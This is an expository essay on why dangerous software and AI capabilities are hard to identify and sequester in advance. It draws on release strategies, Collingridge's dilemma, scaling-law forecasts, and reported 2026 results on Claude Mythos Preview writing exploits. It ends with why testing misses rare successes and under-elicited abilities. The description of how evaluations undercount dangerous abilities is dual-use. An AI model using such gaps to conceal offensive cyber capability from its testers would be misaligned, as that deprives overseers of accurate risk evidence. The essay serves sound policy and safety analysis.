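# Why it is hard to know in advance which software capabilities need to be sequestered

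## What it means to sequester a software capability

Sequestering a software capability means keeping it, or the knowledge behind it, from general use. Governments and developers have tried this with encryption, tools for breaking into computers, and lately AI models that can find security flaws. A restriction works best before the capability spreads. But the reason for it usually becomes clear only after somebody has built the software and seen what it does, and useful software usually spreads quickly.

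### What counts as a capability

A software capability is anything that someone can get a program or an AI model to do, whether or not anyone intended it or has noticed it. Even ordinary programs can have capabilities that nobody intended. For example, if a document viewer handles malformed files badly, an attacker can craft a file that makes the viewer carry out the attacker's own instructions. The viewer had that capability from the day it shipped, though nobody wrote it in. Security researchers call the flaw a vulnerability. They call a working way of using it an exploit, which also shows that the capability was there.

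It is even harder to know what an AI model can do, because developers train it on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, describes such models as "grown, not built", and researchers find out what they can do by observing and testing them. A model's abilities also depend on the tools, prompts and code around it, which engineers call a scaffold. A language model on its own turns text into scores for possible next words, but if it is connected to software that runs the code it writes, it can try the code, read the error message and try again. A model's abilities also differ somewhat from its user's, since a model that cannot write working malicious software unaided may still help a beginner to write some.

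Much of what people would like to sequester is dual use, meaning that the same skill serves both helpful and harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools that detect vulnerabilities may also help attackers find and exploit them. A developer cannot release such a skill for helpful uses without also making it available for harmful ones.

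### The degrees of sequestering

The strictest way to sequester a software capability is not to build it. That leaves nothing to steal or leak, but no one learns whether the fears about it were justified, and the restriction binds only the people who agree to it.

A developer can instead build the system and not publish it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems from 2018 to 2022 along six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The scale covers only systems that have been built. At the closed extreme, outsiders do not know the system exists. In other cases the developer announces the system but does not release it, as Google did with the image generator Imagen. Secrecy has to cover knowledge as well as software, since a technical paper and some training code can make it much easier for others to rebuild the system. Sometimes there is only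 knowledge to protect, as with the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026.

A looser option is to give access only to vetted users, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Typically the software stays on the developer's own servers and users send requests to it, an arrangement the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a controlled interface lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Vetting works much less well when users receive the files themselves because, as Solaiman notes, a recipient can pass them on.

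Staged release widens access step by step so that developers can learn between steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Developers can also stage the form of access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a procedure in which the developer first lets people query a model over the internet, looks for dangerous features, and releases the model's weights only if the remaining risk seems minimal. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A leak can therefore end a stage early. Stability AI began in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

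Full release can mean that anyone may use the software, or that anyone may have a copy. A public chatbot runs on the company's machines, so the company can quickly change it or shut it off. If a developer releases open weights, which anyone can download, it can't change or shut off the downloaded copies.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Copying software costs almost nothing, and each copy works as well as the original and can be copied again. A developer who takes down the download page removes only one of an unknown number of sources. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that takedowns by hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face are a real barrier to many casual users. More determined people can look for a copy that somebody rehosted or stored. A company that hosts a model can fix it for every user at once, but it cannot make people who have downloaded the weights install an update,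 and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once they are out. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself, so the point is harder to dismiss as a closed developer's self-interest. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set their warning levels more conservatively before release, since they will have few controls afterwards. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes a great deal of computing power and skill, so fewer people can misuse such a model than can download it. This narrows the danger for as long as the hardware stays expensive. National borders do little to contain the misuse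 of open weights, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a shared international problem.

Full release is not always a mistake. With open weights, outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and defenders can run a model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for a model too weak to be dangerous, but it is hard to know which models are that weak.

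### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described the general form of this problem before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid the harm a technology does, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While a technology is young, they can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

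People trying to control a technology therefore lack information about its effects at first, and later lack the power to change it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have changed the car's design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded petrol or the car's effects on social life. Today the damage is plain, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge calls this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the one in question, so changing it means changing them too, and people whose living depends on it resist.

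Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as early. Cars took decades to pass from early to late, but a program that anyone can download may do so in an afternoon.

Because people will make mistakes, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily, and to keep other options open. For software, this favours hosting over handing out copies. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money and delays benefits, and that nobody can judge how much of this is worthwhile without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If prediction were impossible, Collingridge's advice would have no basis. But Croy argues that people can predict some things. In 1990 they could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee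 far more than anyone could about the car in 1908. This seems right. A developer choosing between hosting and open weights therefore needs a rough estimate of the possible harm, and can often get one.

### Can control come later, at a price?

A more direct objection is that industrial democracies have often controlled technologies late and still done it well, as Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Manufacturers had put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them clean up. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. Late control plainly worked there, but people died because it came late.

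According to Parson, some of these successes came about because new machines often do harm in familiar ways. Even when an engine is new, chemists already know what burning its fuel releases. In other cases, people knew little about the risk but had strong control over the technology. Few people could calculate the chance of a reactor accident, but trained operators run reactors in a small number of places, and regulators could require several layers of protection. Parson counts catching up as success only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible. Parson says catching up is harder when the harm from a versatile capability depends on how people choose to use it, and when the technology is diffuse and ill defined. Parson lists artificial intelligence among the ill-defined technologies.

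Copied software is a hard case on nearly all of these counts. Old cars wear out, so a standard for new ones eventually reaches the whole fleet, and inspectors can visit the factories. A program does not wear out, and its users can copy it without a factory. Cars became harder to regulate over the years as they became entrenched, but recovering every copy of a downloaded program is impossible from the first day. Late control can still work if it targets whatever the program acts on. If an exploit depends on a flaw in a document viewer, a corrected viewer makes every copy of that exploit useless against the people who install it. Legislators can also punish harmful use. Software that has never left its developer's servers is easier to control because it is rather like the reactor, with few sites and one operator, so the decision to release copies matters a great deal.

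### Two ways to be wrong, and four questions

Anyone who decides whether to sequester a capability can err by leaving a dangerous one unrestricted (a miss) or by restricting a harmless one (a false alarm). Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. A miss is permanent once the software has been copied, while a false alarm can be corrected. This difference favors caution, but less strongly when false alarms are hard to spot. They usually are, because nobody can identify the repairs that a withheld tool would have made, and a tool that nobody may use produces little evidence that it is harmless.

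Deciding whether a capability is dangerous enough to hold back involves four questions, and an answer to one does not carry over to the rest. A hypothetical code-repair program, for example, reads other people's software, finds mistakes and writes corrections. To check a correction, it constructs an input that triggers the original mistake, then confirms that the mistake no longer happens. When the mistake is a vulnerability, that input may be a large part of an exploit.

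Developers and officials may wrongly predict whether a capability will exist. Suppose a developer is planning a larger version of its model. The engineers expect it to fix simple crashes, but it turns out to find vulnerabilities in banking software. If they planned their precautions around the forecast, those precautions won't cover this capability. Or officials might forbid the project because they expect the model to break into banks, when it would only have been able to fix simple crashes.

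Once the program is finished, testers miss the ability because they ask for repairs on short exercises and never think to ask for the triggering inputs. CFG explains why such testing is lopsided. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, testers know that it can lie, but from a hundred honest answers, testers learn only about those hundred situations. Testing can also raise false alarms, since the program may score well on vulnerabilities whose published solutions were in its training data but have little ability to find new ones.

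Even if everyone agrees on what a program can do, whether it will be dangerous in practice depends on how fast the owners of faulty software install corrections and on what attackers already have. If attackers have a free tool that is just as good, withholding this one mainly hurts the people doing repairs. Evaluators may also approve a program because a skilled attacker could do the same work by hand, overlooking the thousands of unskilled people who could do it only with the program.

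A rule that tries to name the capability beforehand can cover too little or too much. If a legislature bans software "designed to attack computers", it will miss the repair program, because its makers designed it to repair software. A ban on "software that finds faults in other software" will cover the repair program, but also the ordinary compiler that tells a student about a missing bracket.

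## Forecasting what a system will be able to do

Until someone builds a system, developers and officials can only forecast what it will be able to do. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that forecasts that depend on future knowledge must fail. His argument proves less than he hoped, but it is a good guide to which parts of a capability people can foresee.

### Popper's argument

Popper gave the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to find laws of history and to predict the future from them. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, reproduces the outline. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

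1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. Popper admitted this was not a proof but claimed to have one elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper*, its result is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

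No forecaster can give officials a list of the specific exploits they will need to sequester, because anyone who can describe exactly which flaw a program will find next year has already found that flaw.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise, that nobody can know future knowledge in advance, is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things nobody knows yet, people might still predict much of what their successors will believe. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they cannot know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to, which is true even if the students know every answer on the exam. The objection seems sound against Popper's claim to a logical proof, but it matters less in practice, since the essay grants that the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated.

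The same essay mentions but sets aside a reply that is more useful here, which is that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Nicholas Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, allows that people can often predict that a discovery will come, though not what it will contain. The more detailed their forecast, the less sure of it they can be. In 2020 anyone could safely have said that software would get better at finding flaws in other software, but nobody could have planned a restriction around so vague a forecast. A prediction that a model finished in early 2026 would write working exploits for a web browser would have been far more useful, but also far more likely to be wrong.

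Popper also accepted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", which are routine in science. He contrasted them with trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. AI developers rely on both conditional predictions and predictions based on trends.

### What the power law predicts

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of about 4.6. The model's loss is its average error over a large body of text.

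Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve as models, data and computing power grow, over many orders of magnitude. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, give a later form of the curve, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

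Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the data became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink by a constant factor each time N or D grows by a constant factor. If α were 0.3, the middle term would fall to half with ten times the parameters and to a quarter with a hundred times. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

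A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. This is a conditional prediction of the sort Popper accepted: if the developer trains a model of this size on this much text, its loss will be about this much.

Loss measures average error over all the text rather than any particular capability, and a skill that someone might want to sequester may account for very little of that average. Suppose one token in a million belongs to code that exploits a flaw, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The model has gone from nearly hopeless to fairly competent at predicting such code, but its average loss has fallen by only four millionths, which is too little to see on the curve. The formula also covers only the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model further, let it use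 more computing power on each answer, and connect it to tools, and each of these can change what it can do.

### Sudden abilities and long tasks

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described how developers could predict a model's loss well and still be surprised by its particular abilities. In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent abilities of large language models*. On some tasks, models below a certain size scored no better than chance and showed no sign of improving, while larger ones did well. If an ability appears this way, developers cannot predict it from the results of small models.

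Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers grade the answers. If a grader gives credit only for a perfect ten-digit sum, an answer with nine correct digits scores zero, the same as gibberish, so a model can improve for a long time before its score changes. If the grader counts correct digits instead, the same models' scores may rise smoothly.

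Long tasks behave the same way. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model must get each one right before going on, and its success at one step doesn't depend on its success at the others. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p^32.

| Reliability at each step | Average steps completed before failing or finishing | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
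| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, raising a system's reliability per step from 90 to 98 percent raises its chance of finishing from about 3 percent to about 52 percent. Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see a large jump in ability from a small improvement per step. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly, so it gives earlier warning that the system may soon be able to finish the task.

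Some testers do record the steps a model completes. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long chain of actions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the institute scores models by the average number of steps they complete. On one of these networks, Cooling Tower, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it at all. A forecaster who knew only how often the other models had finished would have had only zeros to extrapolate from.

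The calculation assumes that steps are independent, but real steps seldom are. An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps through a scaffold, may notice that a step failed and try it again. If it always notices, and a second try also works 90 percent of the time, its reliability per step rises to 99 percent and its chance of finishing rises from 3 percent to 72 percent. This is a larger gain than improving the model's reliability per step from 90 to 98 percent without retries. Steps also differ in difficulty. An average reliability of 98 percent could mean 31 steps that never fail and one that works 36 percent of the time, which would make the chance of finishing 36 percent. Failures may also cluster. A model that fails at every step on one target in ten, and never on the others, has an average reliability of 90 percent per step and finishes 90 percent of its tasks.

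Part of the emergence debate is about which measure people should care about. An exploit that fails at its last step gives an attacker little, so all-or-nothing grading is often the right way to judge danger. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps forecasters, who could get some warning from a finer measure if they know which steps to measure, but it doesn't show that the danger itself increases gradually.

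Grading does not explain every jump, either. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites research in which sharp jumps persisted on continuous measures. Some abrupt changes also happen within a single training run. Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022 and found that every model with more than one layer went through a sudden change after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when it became much better at using earlier parts of a passage to predict later ones. Kendiukhov suggests that loss predicts abilities better than size does, and that a model performs at chance on a hard task until its loss has fallen far enough. This would help forecasters if they knew how far the loss had to fall, but nobody knows that for a skill that no model yet has.

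### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

If jumps were rare, forecasters could treat them as exceptions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted them. Earlier researchers had proposed that a model's score on a task follows a simple curve,

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the score, x is a measure of the model's prediction error on text outside its training data, and a, b and c are constants to fit. Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from an earlier study, most of them well-known tests of language and reasoning, and checked how closely each followed such a curve. Only 18 did, or 39 percent. On the other 28 the scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped.

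Seemingly harmless choices also changed the results. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their prediction error on the same sample of text. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring this error on programming code instead of web pages could reverse which training text looked better for a conversational question-answering test. They also compared two research teams' results on ten shared tasks, and the trends clearly differed on three. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve in one team's results but rose and fell in the other's.

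The 39 percent figure applies to those tasks and models, and it may be somewhat pessimistic. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend because its models were too similar to each other, while the other team tested a wider range of models and did find one. Lourie and colleagues also say that their results describe current practice and that better methods may fix some of the problems. But these caveats don't help a developer who has to decide now whether a particular trend will continue.

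Pimpale and colleagues cite work by David Owen (2024), who found that forecasters could predict a model's combined score over a large set of tasks but not its score on individual tasks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to sequester a capability, because they need to predict one particular skill.

### Forecasting what agents will do

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast agents directly. They compared six methods, some of which worked from computing power and some from the date of release. The method they chose had two stages. They fitted a straight line through the ratings that the best models had earned over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

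rating = c·date + d

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(e·rating + f)))

where c, d, e and f are constants. The S-shape keeps scores between 0 and 100 percent, with slow change near the ends and fast change in the middle.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past data by fitting the curves to older models and predicting newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. For the leading models, the typical error (the root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points. A variant that replaced the public ratings with a combined benchmark score did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but they lacked the data to use it on the newest models. Predicting the ratings from computing power instead of dates gave an error of 19.7 points. It is a little surprising that dates worked better, since a date doesn't cause anything. They think the date stands in for better algorithms and more computing power together. In Popper's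 terms, that makes the link between dates and ratings a trend, which lasts only while progress in both continues at the same pace. Their tests provided little evidence about whether it will last, because some of them predicted only two months ahead.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted how agents would score in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it predicted 54 percent for agents with a simple scaffold and 87 percent for agents whose developers had worked hard on getting the best performance out of them. It predicted that the best agents would reach 90 percent around March 2026. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, it predicted 55 percent for the simple agents and 66 percent for the best ones in January 2026. It predicted that the best would reach 90 percent around December 2026, with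 a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

The software forecast of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was off by only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model early in 2026, scored 80.8 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent that April, according to Anthropic figures that a commenter copied into the Hacker News thread *System Card* (be7a, 2026).

The security forecast predicted a date most of a year too late, although the same method, applied at the same time, was nearly right about ordinary software work. *Section 3*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives Cybench scores of 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and 100 percent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was out by March 2026, so models had passed 90 percent before the forecasters' interval began. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges in its own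 setup, so the comparison is rough, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of two likely reasons. Few people had yet put much effort into eliciting good Cybench scores, and the forecasts left out models that use extra computing power to reason before they answer.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". In Anthropic's internal tests the model almost never developed an exploit on its own. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported what had changed.

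One comparison used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in part of the Firefox browser and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts. A second comparison used about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters a program. Researchers graded the worst crash a model could cause on five tiers, from a simple crash to complete control of the program.

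| Result on the five-tier ladder | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 (the mildest crashes) | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tier 3 | 1 | a handful across tiers 3 and 4 |
| Tier 5 (complete control) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview did slightly more than twice as well as Opus 4.6 at the bottom of the ladder, a large improvement of a familiar kind, and at the top it did something Opus 4.6 had not done at all. This pattern is consistent with how success on long tasks depends on reliability, since moderate gains in reliability can make the last step achievable.

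The Firefox results also look less abrupt on a measure that seems to count partial successes. *Overview*, from the same online summary, gives Mythos Preview a success rate of 84 percent, with 72.4 percent achieving the full result, against 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 produced only two complete exploits, so its 15.2 percent very likely includes partial results. If so, the rate of full success rose from about 1 percent to 72 percent, and the rate including partial success rose from 15 percent to 84 percent. An observer who had the 15 percent figure in March would have had some reason to expect trouble from the next model, though probably not this much.

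A description of a model's weaknesses is a poor forecast if its successor is already in development. Anthropic's statement in March was accurate about Opus 4.6 and included the word "currently", but anyone who used it to predict the coming year would have been wrong within about a month.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is the company's own account, and writing exploits is close to the programming that developers do train for. Still, the account is quite plausible, since a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step gets further in any long task. This means a developer cannot avoid a dangerous skill just by not aiming for it. The same difficulty arose with the hypothetical code-repair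 program, which had to construct a triggering input to check its own repairs.

To estimate how far Mythos Preview exceeded what people could have expected, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI is less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because companies began spending much more on the search at about the same time.

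Anthropic found a similar acceleration in general ability. In its report on the model, the company combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single score, fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, and compared the slopes. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company placed the break. This estimate is based on a small number of models and on few benchmarks hard enough to measure the newest one. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. When Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, Epoch AI found it only modestly better on security benchmarks.

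To explain the bend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, which it has not published. So the slope changed because of new knowledge of the sort Popper said nobody can anticipate. Even a careful forecaster extending the old line could have allowed for a discovery that nobody had made yet only by widening the margin of error.

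### How the forecasters did

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who took the leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

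Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two benchmarks. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On a hard programming benchmark, Todd expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI agents could do tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability. Agents reached that level in April, and Todd's prediction of six hours seems to be on course.

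The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that solving hard problems with known answers would be much easier than having new ideas.

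Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve like Pimpale and colleagues', a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. The first rise looks negligible, but five more steps of the same size bring the score to about 60 percent.

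Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and was one of the forecasters, so the comparison is not neutral. It also covers a period when development sped up, and anyone who expected the usual pace would have predicted too little progress. Forecasters did better on some broad questions, and most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Nearly all the questions were about things like benchmarks and revenue, and forecasters could not be scored on dangerous skills that nobody had thought to ask about.

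Some people conclude from this record, with good reason, that the rise in capabilities was foreseeable from steady trends, even if its date was not. Pimpale and colleagues used two simple curves and came close to predicting the date for SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace by its writers' own estimate. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) points out that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and reports that it now has. Anyone who followed such trends in 2025 should not have been surprised that models would eventually write exploits well.

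But this view is easier to hold in hindsight. A forecaster in early 2025 had at least two trends to choose from, and Todd, who knew both, made a forecast between them. Epoch AI's trend line for security skills also relies partly on hindsight, since it uses benchmarks that other researchers released only after Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score on the old ones, so nobody could have drawn exactly that line in March. And a trend in average ability doesn't show which skill a system will gain next, which a developer has to know before deciding what to hold back.

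The trends seem good enough to show that a dangerous skill is probably coming, and to predict when to within perhaps a year. That is useful warning for slow precautions, such as repairing old software, but much less useful for deciding whether the next model needs restrictions. Even if a developer had had Epoch AI's trend line in advance, they would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but it arrived in April.

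## Why tests can miss what a finished system can do

Running a finished system gives far better evidence of what it can do than a forecast does. But a success is more informative than a failure. A failure shows only that the system fails with the testers' prompts, tools and computing time, and other people may succeed with different ones. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do.

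Even a successful test can overstate what a system can do. A model may have seen the answer during training, or it may break into a program only because the testers switched off the program's defences. Testers can check for such mistakes by examining the successful attempt, but a failed attempt seldom shows whether a different approach would have worked.

Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no method can work out from the code alone what every program can do, so analyzing code cannot always replace testing.

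### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns what programs do, meaning which outputs they return for which inputs, rather than how their code is written. The theorem states that if some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. One such property is returning a working exploit for a particular document viewer on at least one input.

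The proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's. Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice showed that a perfect capability checker would do exactly what Turing had ruled out:

1. Suppose there is a checker that reads any program and correctly reports whether it can return a working exploit.
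2. Pick any program A and any input i, and ask whether A stops when given i.
3. Write a new program T. Whatever input T receives, it first runs A on i and throws away the result. Then it does whatever E does, where E is a program already known to return an exploit.
4. If A stops on i, T reaches its second stage and behaves just like E, so T has the capability. If A runs forever, T never returns anything, so T lacks it.
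5. Give T's code to the checker. Its answer reveals whether A stops on i.

The checker never has to run T, so it cannot get stuck in A's endless loop. It would therefore solve Turing's problem for every A and i, so it cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties. If a program that returns nothing has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

The theorem rules out only a general method that works for all programs. People can still analyse particular programs, and a ten-line calculator clearly will not write exploits. Programmers can also work in restricted languages in which certain errors provably cannot occur. Engineers can build a checker that errs in only one direction, for example by flagging every dangerous program along with some harmless ones.

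The theorem also does not strictly apply to a system with limited memory and running time. A language model reads a prompt of limited length and writes an answer of limited length, so someone could in principle try every prompt. But there are far too many, so testers can only try a sample. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms.

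### How a rare success escapes a test

If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 tries on average, and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails all n tries is 0.999^n.

| Number of tries | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|
| 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

If a model succeeds at a task about once in 1,000 tries, a tester who makes 200 tries will probably see no successes and may report that the model cannot do the task. But a user who makes 10,000 tries should expect about ten successes and will almost certainly get at least one.

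Statisticians interpret an unbroken run of failures with the rule of three. If a system fails in all of n tries, then with 95 percent confidence its true success rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the success rate that would produce no successes in n tries only 5 percent of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for small p is close to 3/n. After 200 failures, the tester can say only that the rate is probably below 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, 10,000 tries would give about 150 successes. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 tries without a success.

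Rare successes matter most when the user can easily recognise them. A program can check automatically whether an exploit worked, whereas a person who asks for 10,000 business plans has to read them all to find the good one.

In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on the code about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A random selection of 200 of those runs would have had a one in five chance of including the one that found the flaw. The other runs produced several dozen further findings.

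The researchers also pointed each run at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. This made the search more efficient than blind repetition. It also shows the main limit of the rule of three, which covers only further tries of the same kind. If a tester's prompt is bad, another 10,000 failures with it would not show whether the model could succeed with a better one.

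### Prompts, tools and later improvements

Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, and researchers call the amount by which a test result falls short of that the elicitation gap. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had a large gap that nobody knew about. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, points out that people discovered step-by-step prompting long after the model was developed. A model asked only for the answer to a word problem has to produce it in one go. If the prompt gets it to write out intermediate steps, it can use each step to work out the next, and large models then solve many problems they would otherwise get wrong, with no change to their weights. A careful tester in 2020 would have had no reason to try this.

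According to a news report that Matuschak quotes, Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, told a conference that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could write JavaScript for websites. Amodei said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only once a million people are using it, and he worried that a developer could build a model that was good at cyberattacks and never notice. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability only after release, it is too late to sequester that capability.

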